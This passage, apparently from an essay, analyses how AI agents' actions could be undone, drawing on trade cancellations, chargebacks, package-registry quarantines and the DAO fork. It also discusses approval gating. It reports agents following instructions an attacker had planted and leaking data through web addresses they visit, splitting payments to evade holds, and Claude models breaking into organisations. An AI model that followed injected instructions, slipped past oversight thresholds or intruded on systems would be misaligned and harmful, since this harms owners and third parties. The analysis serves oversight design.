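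*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", which consists of tools to void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. The paper notes that banks already void fraudulent transactions and social media companies take down posts. Later proposals mostly try to hold an action until somebody has checked it.

### Six conditions, tested on five kinds of action

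Exchanges can cancel trades because their records name both parties, trades settle after a delay, members accept the rules in advance, an officer can measure the error quickly, a company's shares are interchangeable, and the exchanges coordinate their rulings.

This list is an inference from the stock market. The closest published list for AI agents is in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which argues that an owner can restore something exactly only if a full record of its earlier state exists, she can put that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Those requirements suit an owner repairing her own systems, but a rule between strangers also needs an authority and a measure of error, because one of them may want to keep the money.

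The table applies the six market conditions to five things an agent might do.

| Condition | Payment | Published package | Sent message | Disclosed data | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record of both parties | Yes, at banks | Publisher only | Sender and first recipient | First recipient at best | Rarely |
| Delay before it is final | Depends on the payment system | Only if users wait to install | Only if the sender's system holds it | No | No |
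| Authority accepted in advance | Yes, for cards | The registry | The message service, on its own system | Usually none | The machine's owner |
| Quick measure of error | Duplicates and broken limits | Malware scans and reports | Some wrong addresses | Some, such as passwords | Known malware |
| Return like for like | Yes | The listing, but not installed copies | No | No | Only files with backups |
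| Coordination among venues | Within a card network | Weak, because others keep copies | Little | No | No |

For payments, the hardest condition to meet is having a measure of error. A share's price can be compared with the market price, but a payment of $1,200 doesn't by itself show whether it is a mistake. A program can quickly find two payments for the same invoice, or a payment above the owner's limit. It would probably miss the invented online shop's 180 payments of $20 to customers whose orders had arrived on time, because each looks like ordinary compensation. Most of Knight's trades were also at normal prices, and its mistake was making too many of them.

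Counting would work better in both cases. If the shop usually compensates five customers a day, it could hold every payment after the 20th in a day. Only $400 would then have left its account, instead of $3,600.

Records of AI agents' actions are also weaker than stock market records. *Always-On Agents* points out that a system can reverse an action's consequences only if it recorded, at the time, the information needed to find them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and researchers, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that the software used to build agents does not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Even good records usually show only the agent owner's side of a transaction.

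### Chargebacks and instant payments

A cardholder who disputes a payment can ask her bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant through the merchant's bank. The banks decide under the card network's rules, which the merchant accepted in order to take cards. A dispute typically takes weeks.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that chargebacks already deal with many mistakes by AI agents and that current practices are fairly robust. If an agent buys the wrong item or pays an unacceptable price, the bank can often reverse the purchase on the grounds that the agent exceeded its authority.

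That seems optimistic when the owner gave vague instructions. Suppose she tells her agent to buy a concert ticket, and it pays $150 for one on the wrong night. The merchant can reasonably reply that the agent had permission to buy a ticket and received what it ordered. If the bank sides with the owner after the concert, she gets her $150 back and the merchant is left with a ticket it can't resell.

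Instant payments remove most of the delay. An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, and the sender usually can't get it back unless the recipient agrees. Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two ways to do this with x402, a payment standard from Coinbase. The client can pay the agent directly, in which case the agent has the money immediately, or pay into escrow, an account that holds the money and releases it to the agent later.

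A dollar is equally easy to return in all these systems, but they differ in whether anyone has the time and authority to return it. Whoever designed the payment system chose both. An owner who makes her agent pay by card therefore has some protection that a direct stablecoin payment would not give her.

### Removing a software package

Registries such as PyPI can remove a malicious package within hours, but by then many computers may have run it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers published versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, that stole passwords and other secrets from machines that installed them. These attacks were deliberate, but the registry would respond in much the same way if an AI agent had published the packages.

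| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Total time available | 2 hours 32 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |

In those two and a half hours, computers downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

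PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project, which hides it from installation programs and stops its owner from changing it, and they can later lift the quarantine. Before 2024, they could only remove a project completely, which was almost impossible to reverse. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August of that year, and that they cleared one and removed the rest.

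Quarantine is more like a trading halt than a cancellation. Administrators can impose it on a suspicion and investigate afterwards because it is easy to lift. An exchange officer who cancels a trade has to be more certain, because the parties will act on the ruling at once.

Published secrets are as hard to recall as installed packages. npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, warns in *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* that such data is "irreversibly public", because several thousand mirrors copy the registry. It advises users to change any secrets they can.

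Removal can also harm people who had no part in the dispute. In 2016 a developer who had fallen out with the company Kik over a package name withdrew his packages from npm. Many other programs needed one of them, a tiny piece of code called left-pad, and their installations began to fail. Another developer replaced left-pad within ten minutes, and volunteers took over the other 272 affected packages about as quickly. npm blamed the disruption on the abrupt removal.

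npm then restricted removals. A developer could still withdraw a version freely in its first 24 hours, but after that npm would check whether the removal would break other people's installations, and refuse if it would. By the start of 2020 the free period was 72 hours, and npm (2020) relaxed the rule for older packages that met certain criteria. The current ones include fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner, according to npm's documentation.

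The exchanges' rules have no test for whether anyone has relied on a trade, even though cancelling it can hurt a dealer who has already resold the shares. A rule for AI agents could copy npm and bar a reversal once other people have relied on the action. It would need an exception for malware, because a malicious package is most urgent to remove when it has many users.

### The Ethereum fork

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together). On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw that allowed repeated withdrawals within a single transaction, and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million.

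The fund's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether for at least 27 days, because it had gone into a new fund that was still in its setup period. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, told users this the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016). He also passed on a proposal to freeze the money by having the network reject any transaction that moved it. The freeze would have given people more time to decide, without reversing anything.

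Eleven days after the theft, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that attackers could use the freeze to make the network's computers run code without paying the usual fee, which could crowd out legitimate transactions. Developers turned to a "hard fork", a more drastic change that altered the ledger's rules so that the ether would move without its holder's consent.

Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. An online vote set the default in Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, but users could override that setting. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The guaranteed delay had run out six days earlier, but the stolen ether had not been moved.

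Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that about 85% of miners, the operators who added new entries to the ledger, followed the fork. The fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, including ether that volunteers had taken from The DAO to keep it from the attacker. Investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether, and they had already received about 4.5 million ether when Buterin wrote.

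The fork left the theft on the ledger and added a forced transfer that offset it. This makes the fork a compensating action, although Fortune (2016) called it a full rollback.

The investors got their money back, but Ethereum split into two ledgers because some operators refused the fork and kept the original version going as Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had held ether before the fork now held both currencies. A payment on one ledger could sometimes be repeated on the other, so users had to separate their holdings. In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic defended a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference".

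Nearly ten years later, about 75,000 ether was still unclaimed, worth more than $220 million by then, according to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*. That was about 0.6% of the ether the fork had moved. The custodians decided to invest most of the unclaimed ether and spend the income on security work.

The fork also doesn't seem to have created an accepted procedure for the next theft. About three years later, The Defiant reported a poll on whether people would support a similar fork after a hypothetical hack, and 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said such intervention was never acceptable. An online poll about a hypothetical loss is weak evidence, and some respondents might answer differently if the money were theirs. Still, the DAO's investors recovered their ether through an improvised decision that few people could have counted on.

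### Proposals for rollback

Chan and colleagues suggest several uses for rollbacks. If an agent malfunctioned or an attacker hijacked it, users could reverse its actions. If agents spread a worm, a malicious message that makes each recipient pass it on, the operator of their messaging system could take the message down. That would protect agents that hadn't read it yet, but it wouldn't repair those that had.

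Two users could also let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into breaking its own rules. This proposal is the closest to a stock exchange's rule, because both users accept the monitor before they know who will lose. Chan and colleagues do not specify a deadline or a test for error, which took the exchanges years to work out.

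*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also includes rollback, but acknowledges that this part of its design is the furthest beyond what current systems can do.

Rollback can harm people even inside one company. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's changes and the colleague's work. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but did not try to resolve edits that overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row someone had added since.

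An "undo" button that hides such losses may be worse than no button. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, would therefore show the user, before she starts a rollback, which steps the system can and can't restore.

### Holding periods and approval

Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that stop an agent or alert a person when something looks wrong. It calls for the strictest monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse or the agent has wide powers, and it lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. That list is a reasonable default for deciding what to monitor, but it is too blunt for deciding what to undo, because a card payment and an email differ so much in what can be recovered.

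In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes putting a layer of software between an agent and the services it uses. The software would let the agent read files immediately. It would hold internal emails and calendar changes in a queue, where a person could approve them in batches. Purchases, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders would each need explicit approval.

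The author estimates that a person could check 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. An email the agent wrote at 2 p.m. might not go out until 3 p.m., and meanwhile the agent might send a follow-up to a message nobody has received.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes to decide which actions need approval. The classes run from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, for tools that send content to outsiders or that the system doesn't recognise. By default, their system asks a person to approve actions in R2, R3 and R4. Of the 536 tools they classified, 333 were R0 and 115 were R4.

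They then applied several approval rules to recordings of an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on test tasks. In some recordings, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these.

| When the system asks a person | Harmful actions it would have held | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
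| For any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Also for actions that could leak data the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The strictest rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the middle one, with only nine more requests. It caught all 11 by treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it visits. The model dates from early 2025. Nobody received these requests, so the test doesn't show whether people would have refused the harmful ones.

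The strictest rule produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run, which gives some idea of the workload. An agent that did 200 such tasks a day would generate about 315 requests. At miclchen's estimated speed, checking them would take 30 to 80 minutes.

### Holding the money instead

Several proposals would hold the payment in escrow. *TessPay* (2026) would lock a buyer's money until the seller's agent proved that it had done the job, and keep a record for later disputes. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) would also require an agent that handles a client's money, for example to convert it into another currency, to deposit some of its own money first as collateral. If an evaluator rejects the agent's evidence that it did the work, the client gets the fee back.

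*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) deals with purchases such as flights, where the seller reserves something for a limited time. Suppose an agent reserves a $400 seat that the airline will hold until 6 p.m. The $400 goes into escrow, and the airline has a deadline for issuing the ticket. The buyer has a limited time to challenge the result, and the airline's own fare rules determine any refund.

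These designs recreate the gap between a trade and its settlement. They protect a buyer whose seller doesn't deliver, but they help much less when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. If the agent books the wrong flight and the airline issues that ticket, the evidence is correct and the escrow pays the airline. The owner then depends on the fare rules, like any traveller who booked the wrong day.

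### Notice and compensation

For actions that nobody can undo, such as a robot injuring someone, Chan and colleagues suggest prevention or compensation. A leaked address or a false accusation has no market price, as a share does, so a compensation scheme for agents would have to set amounts in advance or let somebody assess each case. Those assessments would take far longer than an exchange's 30 minutes. Collateral, as in *Quantifying Trust*, would at least ensure that some money was available.

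People also need to find out that an incident has happened. Chan and colleagues propose reporting systems that would let both people and agents report incidents. Reports from those dealing with an agent matter most when it runs on its owner's computer, because no company can monitor it there. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting systems did not commit any government or company to respond. Developers may also avoid reporting incidents that would embarrass them. Chan and colleagues point to aviation, where confidentiality makes people less afraid to report.

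The market comparison also suggests requiring developers to tell affected people directly and quickly, as exchanges need to tell dealers about cancelled trades. Only the owner of a stolen password can safely replace it everywhere she uses it, so a confidential report to a regulator doesn't protect her. A deadline that started when the developer discovered the problem would not have helped much after Claude models broke into three organisations, because Anthropic took up to three months to find the incidents. Requiring developers to review the logs of risky tests promptly might have helped more.

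### Objections and replies

Delay can make an agent useless for urgent work, but it need not apply to everything. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", settings that make a computer ignore packages published in, say, the last three days. A three-day wait would have protected a computer from both the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. It would also hold back urgent security fixes, so some automatic update tools skip the wait for those.

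Waiting helps only if somebody is looking for problems in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, some of whom had presumably found the malware by installing it. If everyone waited three days, such reports would come later, and PyPI would depend more on the security researchers who scan new packages. A publisher could also try to change a package after people had come to trust it. PyPI has blocked one way of doing this since July 2026, as its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains.

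A right to reverse mistakes could reward careless operators, as it can in markets. Chan and colleagues suggest making rollback part of an insurance policy, with a premium and a charge for each claim. Suppose a company's agent makes 100 mistaken purchases a year at $50 each, and a $2,000 check would prevent 80 of them. If the company bears its own losses, the check saves it $4,000. If reversals are free, the check saves it nothing. Any charge above $25 per reversal would make the check worth buying; at $30, for example, it would save $2,400.

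Dishonest users are a harder problem. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that someone could make risky deals through an agent and disown the ones that went badly. Suppose a user's agent buys something for $1,000 that is equally likely to rise or fall by $100. If he can keep it after a rise and blame the agent after a fall, his expected gain is:

½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50

The seller loses the same amount on average. A $30 charge would not stop the buyer, because he would pay it only half the time. The exchanges dealt with this problem by judging the price instead of the firm's account of what it had intended, and by setting a short deadline for complaints. A rule for agents could similarly allow cancellation only for errors that appear in the records, such as a duplicate payment or a purchase above a limit the seller could see, but it would also exclude many honest complaints.

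People can game thresholds. If a system holds payments above $500, an attacker who controls an agent can make ten payments of $499. A limit on the daily total would catch that, but the attacker could then spread the payments over several days or accounts. People could also trigger a reporting threshold on purpose, by filing false reports to get a rival's package quarantined. In 2024 PyPI considered requiring reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one other user. Under that rule, other users could not trigger a quarantine without a trusted researcher, no matter how many of them filed reports.

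The labels on tools are another target. Many tools for AI agents come with their maker's description of whether they can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi compared those descriptions with their own classification for 481 tools and found that they differed for 118. For 20 tools, a system that trusted the maker's description would have skipped an approval that Waghmare and Sufi's classification required.

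Their own labels are uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, only 75 of his ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. Exchange officers can disagree about the right reference price, but rarely about how far one price is from another.

No authority covers everyone an agent might affect, especially across borders. Private rules can partly replace such an authority. Card networks settle disputes between banks in different countries because the banks have agreed to their rules, and PyPI can quarantine a package wherever its publisher lives. A marketplace for agents could likewise require every participant to accept reversals ordered within an hour of a deal, but its decisions would bind only participants. If an agent there leaked a customer list to an outsider in another country, the marketplace could expel the agent's owner and pay the customers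 from the owner's collateral, but it could not order the outsider to delete the list.
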